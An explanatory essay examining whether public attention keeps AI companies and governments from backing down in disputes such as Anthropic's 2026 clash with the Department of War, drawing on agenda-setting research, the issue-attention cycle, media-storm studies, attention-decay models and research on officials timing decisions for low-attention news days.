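# Public attention in disputes between AI companies and governments

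## What the disputes are about and when a public position counts as held

Governments regularly want things from technology companies that the companies would rather not give. Lawyers and officials settle most of these disagreements in private. In a few, a chief executive publicly refuses, a minister or a general responds, and the dispute is national news for some weeks. Coverage then declines, usually before the dispute is over, while contracts still come up for renewal, judges still rule and officials still write regulations. What happens to each side's position after the coverage declines?

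Public attention may keep both the company and the government from backing down until people look away. But a company might also hold its position because its engineers would otherwise quit, or because a court order binds it, in which case the news coverage had little to do with the result. Distinguishing these explanations requires defining what the state asked for, what "attention" means, and when a position counts as held.

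The demands come in four kinds.

1. Unrestricted use of a product. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, to allow military use for any lawful purpose.
2. Access to user data. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone.
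3. Removal of content, or payment, under a new law. In 2023 Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers, and Meta took news off Facebook and Instagram there instead.
4. Control over a release. In 2026 the US government pressed AI companies over when, and to whom, they could release their strongest models.

The kind of demand affects who can check on a refusal. When Meta blocks news in Canada, every Canadian user can see it. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a military is using an AI model for something the vendor ruled out, because the work runs on classified networks. The kind of demand also affects how much each side needs the other. A military that dislikes one vendor's terms can buy from a competitor, while a police force that wants one particular phone opened may have no other company to turn to. A company waiting for permission to release a finished model loses sales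 every week, so it has a reason to settle whether or not the public is watching.

### Agenda setting

Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people and officials think about, rather than on their opinions of those issues. The idea goes back to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in 1922 that people know most of public life only through the pictures that others supply. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested it empirically during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published the results in 1972.

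They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet settled on a candidate, and asked them which issues mattered most. They also measured how much emphasis each issue received in the newspapers, network television news and news magazines that reached the town. For the main campaign issues, the correlation between the voters' ranking and the media's was about +.97, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

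The Chapel Hill correlation is too high to rely on, since it comes from one town, one month and a handful of issues. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, later counted more than 300 published studies and reported that the great majority of the correlations were +.50 or higher. The individual results he lists range from +.39 for a mayoral election in a Tokyo suburb to +.78 for US news magazines and national polls across the 1960s and +.90 for the leading daily newspaper in Pamplona. The effect is real and often large, but the Chapel Hill result is at the top of the range.

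A worse problem is that a single comparison cannot establish which way the influence runs. Editors may print what readers already worry about, or both may be reacting to the same events. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, complained that one-off comparisons had produced considerable confusion, and ran experiments instead. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch what looked like the previous evening's network news on four consecutive days. They spliced eighteen minutes of real but older stories about weaknesses in US defences into one group's broadcasts, while the other group saw no defence stories.

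Before the first broadcast, viewers in the defence group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems. Afterwards they ranked it second, behind inflation, while its rank in the control group did not change. A second experiment similarly moved pollution from fifth to second. Extra stories about inflation had no effect, which the researchers attributed to a ceiling effect because participants had already scored its importance at 18.5 out of 20.

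So coverage can cause concern. The groups were tiny (thirteen people saw the defence stories in the first experiment, fifteen did not), but later work supports the same conclusion. The experiments don't show how long the concern lasts, which is what we would most want to know about a dispute that goes on for months. Participants filled in the final questionnaire only 24 hours after the last broadcast.

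Iyengar and colleagues also found that viewers who had seen many stories on a problem gave it more weight when they judged the president's overall performance, an effect they named priming. Priming is one way coverage of a dispute can affect the officials involved. While the story runs, people may judge a defence secretary partly on how he handles one software vendor, and later on something else.

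Coverage also affects which aspects of an issue people have in mind. McCombs calls this a second agenda, of attributes, and found that US news coverage of social welfare in 2000 correlated at +.60 with how voters talked about it. The distinction between what people think about and what they think is therefore less clear than the definition suggests. News outlets can present a dispute over military AI as a story about surveillance or about a private company trying to overrule the armed forces, so each side has good reason to care how the dispute is described.

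### Three kinds of attention

"Attention" to a dispute can mean media, public or government attention. Media attention is the amount of coverage an issue gets. Public attention is what people notice. Government attention is what officials spend their time on, such as holding hearings, drafting contracts and litigating cases. A related term, salience, means how much an issue matters to the public at a given time, compared with other issues. Pollsters usually measure it with a version of an old Gallup question about the most important problem facing the country.

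Heavy coverage does not guarantee public concern. McCombs cites the scandal over President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky as the great failure of agenda setting. The coverage was enormous and lasted for months, and most Americans knew about the scandal but did not treat it as relevant to how well Clinton governed.

He attributes this to differences in people's "need for orientation", which depends on whether a topic seems relevant to them and, if it does, on how uncertain they feel about it. The correlation between the issues on television news and the issues people thought important was +.05 among those with a low need and +.55 among those with a high need. For newspapers, the figures were +.29 and +.68.

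Most people would be very uncertain about a dispute between an AI company and a defence ministry, but uncertainty only matters once a topic seems relevant, and many people will see a contract clause about military software as somebody else's business. The Gallup question is also a poor measure here, because people might name "national security" or possibly "AI" as the country's most important problem but are unlikely to name a procurement dispute. The agenda-setting studies are good evidence about broad issues, but applying them to a single dispute is an extrapolation.

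Public concern does not guarantee government action. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for months. Guber and Bosso (2012), in *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse*, found that the spill had no demonstrable impact on US energy policy. News coverage came to focus on whether BP would clean up and compensate Gulf residents, worries about the economy returned, and within a year the Obama administration had reinstated deepwater drilling.

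Guber gives two reasons that also apply to other issues. The first is that public interest tends to surge and fade on its own, a pattern the economist Anthony Downs named the issue-attention cycle. Once it fades, organised interests with money at stake face no competing pressure from the public. The second is that American government divides power among Congress, the president, the courts and the states, so a brief majority has trouble getting anything through all of them before it dissolves.

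Officials can also keep working on something that almost nobody else is following. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported for a specialist defence outlet that the Pentagon was still moving its classified AI work off Claude in September 2026, almost seven months after Anthropic's refusal. Migrating software is a job with a deadline, and it continues without press coverage. A fall in coverage is thus weak evidence that a government has lost interest.

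### Four tests of whether a position held

A public position is a limit or demand that a company or government has stated openly and that others can check against its later conduct. A company's position counts as held if it passes four tests.

1. Statement: the company has not changed what it says in public.
2. Terms: the written terms, in contracts and published usage policies, have not changed either.
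3. Supply: what the company provides or withholds matches its statement and its terms.
4. Cost: the company has paid a price for its position, and could have stopped paying by giving in.

A public position counts as held only if the company kept it despite a loss it could have avoided by giving in. If nobody has pushed against a limit, there is no way to know whether it is firm. A contract lost to a rival's better product doesn't count, because giving up the position would not have brought it back. If publicity from a refusal brings in customers and recruits, the lost contract overstates what the company gave up.

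Outsiders can tell whether a company has held a public position only if the position is specific. "We are committed to responsible use" is compatible with nearly any conduct. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) is more specific. In it, Anthropic's chief executive named two uses the company would not support: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. He listed what the department had threatened, including a supply-chain risk designation, which is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems and bars the supplier from defence work. He also made clear that yielding would mean accepting "any lawful use" and removing the two safeguards, so an outsider knows what to look for.

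Amodei offered to keep supplying the military with the two limits in place, so a soldier using Claude to plan logistics would not show that Anthropic had given in. He gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's systems are not reliable enough, and he allowed that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. If Anthropic later decided that its models had become reliable and the oversight adequate, it could sell them for autonomous weapons and still have held its position as written, though one would want to see the reliability data behind that decision.

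An invented case shows how the tests can give different results. Larkfield, a company that makes speech-recognition software, announces in March that it will never help the police transcribe private phone calls in bulk. The interior minister is furious and bars Larkfield from government work, and the story leads the news for two weeks. In September Larkfield licenses its software to a contractor, under an agreement that doesn't mention phone calls. The contractor builds the software into a product for the interior ministry, and by November the police are using it to transcribe calls in bulk. The March announcement is still on Larkfield's website, and the company's published usage policy still forbids the practice.

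Larkfield passes on statement and fails on supply. Anyone can check its website in a minute and will conclude that nothing has changed. Finding the contractor's agreement takes a reporter with sources several weeks, and newsrooms are more likely to pay for that work while the story is big. If fading attention does damage, we should expect it to affect supply first. Evidence about supply is also the weakest, since contracts are often confidential and military use is often classified. In some cases, outsiders won't know whether a company has kept to its position.

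With small changes, the same tests work for governments. Does the government still make the demand in public? Do its contracts, orders and rules still contain it? Does the government act on the demand in what it buys, uses and enforces? Has it suffered a loss, such as doing without a tool it wanted, that it could have avoided by accepting the company's limit?

A government's position is harder to score, partly because its officials can publicly disagree with each other. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned. The sensible course is to score the department that made the demand and to note when others in the same government undercut it.

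A government can also take months to act on its stated position. The administration branded Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, but parts of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, lost access to an Anthropic model only around June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Pentagon kept using Claude to analyse intelligence until about October, when the BBC learned that it had stopped, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* in the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre (2026). For months, the department relied on a product it had officially labelled a danger. An orderly phase-out would look much the same from outside, and the department did eventually stop, so its position counts as held, although it was slow to act. Other government statements can't be checked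 at all. In February a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, as DW reported, but no outsider can audit that.

A party can lose in court without backing down from its public position. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found in the summer of 2026 that the Pentagon had acted illegally against Anthropic, but that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one. If the court rehears the case and strikes the designation down, the government's written terms would change, but the Pentagon would not have backed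 down. Similarly, a company that hands over data only after its last appeal fails has not backed down.

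## How attention to an issue rises and fades

News coverage of an issue usually rises fast and declines more slowly, and the decline is poor evidence that anyone has dealt with the issue. Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of this pattern in his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology", which used the American environmental movement as its example. He called the pattern the "issue-attention cycle" and divided it into five stages.

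1. Pre-problem: the problem exists, and may be severe, but only specialists pay attention to it.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: some event brings the problem to public notice, and people demand quick action and expect it to work.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive, or would take something away from those who benefit from the present arrangement.
4. Gradual decline: some people get discouraged and others get bored, and by then a newer issue is usually competing for their interest.
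5. Post-problem: the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, although the problem may be as large as ever.

A company's public refusal of a government demand is the sort of event that starts an alarmed discovery. The stage of realising the cost is harder to apply to such a dispute, because the public doesn't visibly pay for a vendor's limits on military use or for their removal, so people may go straight from alarm to boredom.

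Downs did not think every issue follows this pattern, and he gave three conditions for those that do (Simonpoli, 2023). First, most people do not suffer from the problem themselves, so nothing in their daily lives reminds them of it. Second, the arrangements that cause the problem benefit a majority or a powerful minority, who would lose from reform. Third, the problem is not dramatic enough to hold the public's attention once it is no longer new.

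A dispute over an AI vendor's contract meets these conditions very well. Few people will read the contract, the military and rival vendors gain from looser terms, and what follows the ultimatum is mostly procurement paperwork and appeal briefs. Even if mass surveillance affected nearly everyone, people who didn't notice it wouldn't get the daily reminders that sustain attention.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) pointed out that Downs based his theory on his own impressions and measured nothing. He was also inconsistent about how widely it applies. In one place he applied it to most key domestic problems, and in another he conceded that some major problems escape it. Later critics objected that five stages are too many, that Downs ignored how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another, and that he neglected the ways attention can last.

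The critics are probably right about the number of stages, but the number matters little compared with the links between issues. A war or a surveillance scandal could revive interest in an old dispute over military AI even if neither party did anything, and Downs's stages give no way to anticipate that.

### What remains after the decline

Downs also wrote that problems that have been through the cycle almost always get a "higher average level of attention, public effort, and general concern" than those the public has yet to discover. If he was right, a dispute that has left the front pages should still get more scrutiny than it did before the refusal.

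Peters and Hogwood tested this claim on the US government. They counted 2,071 changes to federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, using them as a sign of what officials were working on. Each change created a new body, abolished one without replacing it, or replaced one with another that had a similar task. Nearly every policy area had one clear peak decade. They compared activity before and after the peak in five areas (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation) and found that it was on average 66% higher afterwards.

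The 66% figure is less reliable than it looks. The data begin in 1933, and the researchers counted everything up to mid-1982 as part of the 1970s, so the decades have very different lengths. Transportation had about 20 changes a decade before its peak in the 1960s and 22 after it, but those 22 cover twelve and a half years, so the yearly rate was lower than before the peak. Education's busiest decade was the 1970s, the last in the data, so there is no later period to compare it with. Defence went from 13 changes in the 1930s to 81 in the 1950s, an increase that the Cold War explains better than attention cycles do.

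Welfare supports Downs's claim most clearly, with 7 to 11 changes a decade before its peak in the 1960s and 25 after it. Changes in international affairs also increased. His claim is therefore plausible for some policy areas, but the evidence is limited. It also covers only government attention, and news coverage could fall to its earlier level while officials kept working on the issue.

The researchers compared the timing of organisational changes with 79 Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and organisational change peaked in the same decade. In four, organisational change peaked one decade later, and only in welfare did it peak first. This is consistent with government following public concern, though a decade is a very coarse unit for studying a dispute that leads the news for three weeks.

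A more useful question, which Downs left open, is whether people realise the cost before or after the government acts. If they realise it before, enthusiasm fades and leaves nothing behind. If they realise it after, agencies already have budgets, staff and clients, and do not "automatically self-destruct" when interest declines. Employees want to keep their jobs, and clients may have a legal right to be consulted, so governments tend to rearrange such agencies rather than close them. In commerce, these rearrangements, or successions, made up 38% of the changes during the New Deal of the 1930s and 76% in the following decade.

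How soon anyone signs something binding may matter more than how much public attention a dispute attracts at its peak. For example, a legislature might react to a dispute over military AI by passing a law in the third week that requires the defence ministry to report each year on its use of AI in surveillance. After attention fades, the ministry still has to write the report, and legislators will complain if it doesn't arrive. If the same bill were still in committee in the twentieth week, it would probably never pass.

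Measures against a company, such as the supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic, can also outlast news coverage. A designation stays in force until an official or a court removes it, and the Pentagon was still carrying this one out in September 2026. But binding measures are not permanent, as the return of deepwater drilling after the Gulf oil spill showed.

### Competition for space and media storms

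Attention to an issue also declines because other issues draw it away. Big Think describes a 1988 study in which the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk compared social problems to species in an ecosystem, competing for limited attention and resources. Most problems never reach the public.

For a company waiting for a story to fade, it matters whether the audience is bored or other stories have displaced the dispute. Boredom should make coverage keep falling whatever else happens. Displacement should make coverage fall fastest when news pressure is high (when other big stories fill the day's news), and coverage may recover in a quiet week.

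Competition for news space is most severe during a media storm, a sudden, large and sustained burst of coverage of one story across many outlets. Hardy's *Media Storms* (2016) treats news space as zero-sum, so a storm pushes other issues aside regardless of their importance. She gives the example of the wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton, which left the public with less information about policy. An AI dispute could displace other news in the same way, or be displaced itself.

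Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave defined media storms in measurable terms in 2014. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) adopted their thresholds in *The non-linear effect of information on political attention*: coverage of a topic must increase by at least 150% on the previous week, take up at least 20% of the front page, and last at least a week. The New York Times had 112 such storms between 1996 and 2006, or about ten a year. Its front page carried just under eight stories a day, so a storm took roughly eleven front-page stories in a week, which is a lot for a contract dispute.

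Walgrave and colleagues also found that, during a media storm, an extra story had a larger effect on the number of congressional hearings than at other times. They excluded defence, foreign trade and international affairs because the media and Congress interact differently on those subjects, so the finding may not apply to a dispute with a defence department.

Other thresholds give very different counts. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023), in *When it Rains, it Pours*, used software to group 4.2 million online articles from 815 US outlets into stories. They counted a story as a storm if coverage lasted at least a week and at least five outlets each gave it 3% or more of their output over some three-day period. They found 98 storms in 21 months, or about 56 a year. This higher rate almost certainly doesn't mean that storms became more than five times as common after 2006. *Reap the Wild Wind*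 (2024) notes that researchers have yet to settle how long or how explosive a storm must be, so a claim that a dispute "was a media storm" means little without the thresholds.

The studies agree better on how media storms develop. The storms that Litterer and colleagues found lasted 15 days on average, close to the 14.5 to 16.7 days in earlier work. Half were over within 11 days, and the longest ran for 54. Average coverage rose steeply for about three days, fell steadily until day ten, and then declined much more gradually. Storms peaked most often on the first day.

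The surge may have two causes. Once an outlet has covered a story heavily, its editors consider further developments newsworthy even if they would otherwise have ignored them. Outlets also copy each other, because none wants to miss a story that the others have. Some of the editors Hardy interviewed said they kept covering a story for as long as they felt the public wanted more. Since they can't run the same item twice, they look for new angles, so a story about a contract can turn into one about surveillance, a chief executive's character or the future of war.

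Thirteen of the 98 storms peaked on day 15 or later, and eight of those were about events with an expected climax, such as a trial, an election or a vote in Congress. Coverage of the trial of Derek Chauvin, the policeman who killed George Floyd, peaked on the day of the verdict, 48 days after the story began. Disputes between companies and governments also have many such dates, including ultimatums, hearings and rulings, so we should expect several peaks, each a new occasion for one side to back down publicly. The Clinton and Lewinsky scandal produced several separate storms in the New York Times.

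It is unclear whether a defence dispute is likely to set off a storm. The 2014 study found that most storms concerned government operations, defence or international affairs. Litterer and colleagues found defence and international affairs less common in storms than in other coverage. The findings might differ only because the data cover different events. The earlier data include the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, while the later data cover the pandemic and a presidential election.

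### How fast attention declines

Several researchers have tried to write the decline as a formula. Cristian Candia and colleagues published the best-known one in 2019, and Candia and Uzzi (2020) set it out in full in *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity*. They assume that attention comes from communicative memory, which people sustain by talking to each other, and cultural memory, which they sustain through records such as articles, books and official documents. Talk dies down quickly and records lose readers slowly, so total attention falls steeply at first and then levels off.

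Total attention at time t is S(t) = u(t) + v(t), where u(t) is the part that comes from talk and v(t) is the part that comes from records.

u(t) = N × e^(−(p + r)t)

v(t) = N × r / (p + r − q) × [e^(−qt) − e^(−(p + r)t)]

- N is total attention at the start, all of it from talk.
- p is the rate at which talk ends in oblivion.
- r is the rate at which talk turns into records.
- q is the rate at which people forget the records.
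- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The formula covers only the decline. Attention also attracts more attention, because people are more likely to notice what others are already discussing. The full model accounts for this with a separate multiplier.

In an invented example, a dispute gets 1,000 stories a week at its peak, and the weekly rates are p = 0.60, r = 0.05 and q = 0.05. The part of attention from talk then halves about every week, and the part from records halves about every fourteen weeks. The share of talk that turns into records is r / (p + r), about 8%. The results, in stories per week, are as follows.

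| Weeks after the peak | From talk (u) | From records (v) | Total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 522 | 36 | 558 |
| 3 | 142 | 60 | 202 |
| 6 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 9 | 3 | 53 | 56 |
| 12 | 0 | 46 | 46 |

Coverage falls by about 800 stories a week in the first three weeks and by about 10 a week in the last three. Shortly after the fourth week, records start to account for more coverage than talk does. From then on, nearly all the remaining stories depend on a written record that reporters can return to, such as a lawsuit, a designation or a published policy. Without such records (r = 0), the dispute would have vanished from the news by the twelfth week. A party that wants continued scrutiny should therefore create records while people are still talking, and a party that wants the matter forgotten should avoid creating them, for example by settling by telephone.

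The numbers in the table are not a forecast, because the formula comes from data on papers, patents, songs, films and athletes over years and decades. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) warns that a model of yearly decline would not apply to day-to-day changes.

In *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, West, Leskovec and Potts (2021) tracked daily mentions of 2,362 public figures in the year before and the year after their deaths. The best-fitting formula was S(t) = a × t^(−b) + c, where t is days since the death, a is the size of the initial burst, b sets how fast the burst fades and c is a constant floor. It fitted better than the formula with two exponential rates. For news, b was 1.34, so the burst had shrunk to about 5% of its first-day size by day 10 and about 1% by day 30.

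In the typical case, the floor, c, was close to the amount of coverage the person got before dying, so the death brought no lasting increase. This fits poorly with Downs's expectation that attention would settle above where it began. About 7% of the people, most of them already well known, did get a large and lasting increase. A death is a single event, whereas a dispute keeps producing rulings and deadlines, so coverage of a dispute ought to decline less smoothly and perhaps less completely.

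The evidence is mixed on whether people lose interest faster than they used to. Candia and Uzzi studied physics papers from 1950 to 1999 and US patents from 1976 to 1995, and found that physicists and inventors forgot earlier work faster as the volume of papers and patents grew. West and colleagues cite earlier research on news archives, which found that the duration of fame did not shrink over the past century. Neither result concerns political disputes, so neither is a reason to assume that a standoff in 2026 had to fade faster than Apple's with the FBI in 2016.

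### How to measure attention

Researchers usually measure attention by counting news stories or online searches, or by asking people in polls how much they have heard, but all three measures can be misleading.

Story counts depend on which outlets and search terms are used. The front page of the New York Times is a reasonable proxy for national news, but the defence and technology press can cover a dispute for months without it appearing there. A search for "Anthropic" returns stories about product launches and funding rounds along with the dispute, while a search for "supply-chain risk" misses all coverage from before the government used the phrase.

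The software Litterer and colleagues used to group articles linked two articles only if they appeared less than eight days apart. A dispute that goes quiet for eight days or more is therefore split into two stories, and perhaps neither is large enough to count as a storm.

Raw totals also rise when outlets publish more of everything, so it is better to use the share of all stories, as West and colleagues did. They also plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, because on an ordinary one the spike after a death makes the rest hard to see. In the invented dispute above, the 46 stories in the twelfth week would likewise barely be visible next to the peak of 1,000, although most policy issues never get 46 stories in a week.

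Search volume is closer to public attention, since people have to care enough to search. Candia and Uzzi describe such figures as spillovers of attention rather than attention itself. People search for what they don't yet know, so a reader who follows a dispute closely in one newspaper may never search for it. Google Trends, the usual source, sets the highest point in the chosen period to 100 and scales everything else to it, which makes any decline from a sharp peak look like a collapse. Search volume is also harder to interpret for AI companies, because many people who search for "Claude" just want to use it.

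Polls that ask how much people have heard about a story measure public attention most directly, but they rely on memory and honesty. Some respondents say they have heard "a little" about anything a pollster mentions. A worse problem is that pollsters ask about a dispute when it is big news and seldom repeat the question five months later, so they measure attention at its peak but not as it declines. Gallup has for decades asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, but Peters and Hogwood caution that war and the economy can crowd out other issues that also interest the public.

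The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the median case West and colleagues studied, mentions after a death rose about 95-fold in the news and about 281-fold on Twitter. From one month to a year later, Twitter mentions were still nearly 4% above their old level, while news mentions had returned to theirs. For a dispute that runs for most of a year, the least bad option is probably to plot the share of stories about the dispute itself in a fixed set of outlets, on a logarithmic scale with the dates of hearings and deadlines marked, though this share reflects only what editors chose to publish.

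## What officials do when the news is elsewhere

Officials may behave differently once a story leaves the news, but comparing their conduct before and after cannot show that the loss of coverage was the reason. Serious problems attract both more coverage and more government action, so the two would rise and fall together even if officials ignored the news. Officials also brief reporters on things they already plan to do, in which case the policy leads to the coverage. And by the time interest in a dispute has faded, contracts have expired, judges have ruled and some of the people involved have changed jobs, any of which could also explain a change in what officials do.

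Economists avoid these problems by studying times when coverage fell for unrelated reasons. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. US network news covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, a storm of similar size had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief.

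Two storms are weak evidence, but *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) applied the same reasoning to about 5,000 natural disasters. Its method, instrumental variables, uses competing news as a substitute for a random experiment and rests on two assumptions. Researchers can check the first, that competing news reduces coverage of the disaster, but can only partly check the second, that it affects relief in no other way. A school shooting in Georgia doesn't make a storm in India less deadly, but a very big story could take up the ambassador's time and so reduce relief even if he didn't care about publicity.

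### How researchers compute news pressure

Researchers can measure news pressure, the extent to which other big stories fill the day's news, because the US networks' evening news has a fixed half-hour slot. Producers put the biggest stories first and give them more time, so long opening items leave less time for other stories.

Eisensee and Strömberg measured news pressure by adding up the time each network gave to its first three items and taking the median across networks. On 5 August 1968 those items took 490 seconds on ABC, 430 on CBS and 600 on NBC, so news pressure was 490 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. It was about sixteen and a half minutes, the highest value of 1995, on the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder. There is no usable value for 11 September 2001 because the networks abandoned the half-hour format.

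Researchers also have to remove the story they are studying. Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, give an example from 9 March 2009, when President Obama signed an executive order on stem cell research. CBS spent 340 of its 1,160 seconds on the order. The next three items ran for 20, 120 and 30 seconds, or 170 in all, which the researchers scaled up to the length of the full broadcast:

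170 × 1,160 / (1,160 − 340) ≈ 240 seconds

Without the scaling, any day with heavy coverage of an order would look like a quiet day for other news, which would make a real tendency to sign orders on busy news days harder to find. To apply the measure to a dispute over military AI, a researcher would drop every item about the dispute and scale up the rest in the same way.

### Less of what earns credit

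The disaster study covers 5,212 disasters between 1968 and 2002. The networks reported on roughly a tenth of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about a fifth. When news pressure was 2.4 minutes higher over the 40 days after a disaster, coverage was 4 percentage points less likely and relief was 3 points less likely. Disasters during the Olympic Games were about 5 points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to get relief. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one at an ordinary time.

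News coverage matters most when relief is otherwise uncertain. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was certain to get relief with or without coverage, and many small floods were certain not to. Among disasters that the networks would cover only on a slow news day, coverage raised the chance of relief by an estimated 70 percentage points or so. The standard error is about 25 points, so the true figure could be much lower. Averaged over all disasters, the effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

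The big stories might have distracted officials rather than reporters. To test this, the researchers dropped the third of observations with the highest news pressure in each year. The estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, although the smaller sample made some of the underlying estimates too imprecise to be significant. The test makes distraction among officials a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

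Sending relief usually brings a politician good publicity, so there is less reason to do it when nobody is watching. Acts that bring criticism should be more appealing at those times.

### Choosing the day

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, looked for that pattern in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They compared daily records of attacks by both sides from 2000 to 2011 with US television news. They also listed predictable news events, such as presidential inaugurations, general elections and the football World Cup. Israeli forces attacked on 53.2% of the days just before such events and on 38.7% of other days, according to Zhuravskaya's summary in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (2017). There were also about one and a half times as many victims per day just before these events as on other days. Palestinian attacks showed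 no such pattern.

A coincidence of calendars would not explain why only some kinds of attack were linked to US news, though it could produce a gap like that. The link held for attacks with heavy weapons, which more often kill civilians. It was absent for attacks with light weapons and for targeted killings, which the army carries out whenever it gets the chance. Attacks also did not become more frequent around deadly US disasters, which fill the news but cannot be planned around.

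Analysts who watched the news reports for the researchers also found that those broadcast the day after an attack were much more likely to include funerals and interviews with victims' relatives than those broadcast on the day itself. This would explain why attacks cluster on the eve of a big event, since the most damaging footage then airs on the same day as news of an election or an inauguration.

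US presidents seem to do something similar with executive orders, which direct the government without a vote in Congress. Djourelova and Durante studied every order from 1979 to 2016. On an average day, the chance that the president signed at least one was 10%. That chance was 2.3 percentage points higher when news pressure the next day was five minutes higher. This held only under divided government, when the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber of Congress. Orders on routine government operations and orders that the news had discussed in advance did not follow the pattern.

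Presidents signed more executive orders just before days full of predictable news, such as campaign events, economic news and sport, but not around unpredictable events such as earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings. On September 11, 2001, Jo Moore, a British government adviser, sent her superiors a memo recommending that they use the day to release "anything we want to bury". Presidents apparently seldom act that quickly with executive orders, presumably because lawyers have to draft them first.

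The effect is modest. Five minutes of news pressure is about two standard deviations, roughly the difference between an ordinary day and an unusually busy one. We would expect presidents to sign orders on about 100 of every 1,000 days that precede ordinary news days, and on about 123 of every 1,000 that precede very busy ones. So more than four fifths of the signings before very busy days would have happened anyway. The study also cannot show whether a president would have signed a given order at all without a busy news day.

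### Changing the decision

Evidence from the US House of Representatives suggests that distraction changes the decision itself. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, studied 666 votes on bills between 2005 and 2018. For each bill, they used the industries and causes of local political donors to estimate what a representative's constituents wanted. These estimates agreed well with surveys and California ballot results. The researchers then added up the money the representative had received from interest groups on the opposite side.

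The researchers compared votes on ordinary days with 63 votes that fell just before, during or just after a deadly disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting. For example, on 17 June 2015 a gunman killed nine people in a church in Charleston, South Carolina, and the next day the House voted to repeal a tax on medical devices. They left out bills connected to the event, such as an immigration bill after a terrorist attack.

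Representatives voted with their constituents 74.1% of the time. On ordinary days, those who had received one standard deviation more money (about $11,000) from groups opposed to their constituents' position were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote against their constituents. When a shock such as a hurricane dominated the news, the same difference in money was associated with a 20.8-point increase. The 8.3 points may partly reflect groups giving to politicians who already agree with them. The additional 12.5 points are better evidence that money influences votes, because a hurricane doesn't change who gave money to whom.

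The 20.8 figure calls for caution because 63 votes is a small sample and the effect was absent on days with a moderate amount of distracting news. The comparison also depends on a few very large donations. When the researchers capped these, one standard deviation was only about $3,600. An increase of that size in opposing money was associated with 13.6 points more votes against constituents on ordinary days, and a further 4.5 points after a shock. By this estimate, opposing money is about 1.3 times as powerful after a shock as on ordinary days, compared with 2.5 times in the headline figures.

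Representatives who were about to retire responded to shocks almost exactly as their colleagues did. If fear of voters normally keeps representatives in line, retiring members should have responded less, because they no longer faced reelection. Balles and colleagues suggest that these members may still care about their reputation or their party, which is possible, but the result fits the theory poorly.

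The executive orders and House votes suggest that low attention affects when presidents issue orders and how representatives vote. A president who has already decided on an order can pick a better day for it. Representatives usually can't pick the day of a vote, but they can vote differently when a distraction arrives. This may be why presidents respond only to predictable news, while representatives respond to surprises.

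Party leaders may bring up awkward bills just after a shock, when members are most willing to vote for them. Under divided government, bills voted on just after a shock put 9.4 more majority-party members in conflict between donors and constituents; the average was 7.3. But only seven bills closely fitted this pattern, and the effect of money after a shock was about as large without them.

Suppose 74 out of 100 representatives would normally vote with their constituents, and each then receives an extra $11,000 from groups on the other side. The headline figures imply that about 66 would still do so on an ordinary day, and about 53 just after a shock. That 13-vote difference could easily decide a close bill, though more than half of the representatives would still vote with their constituents.

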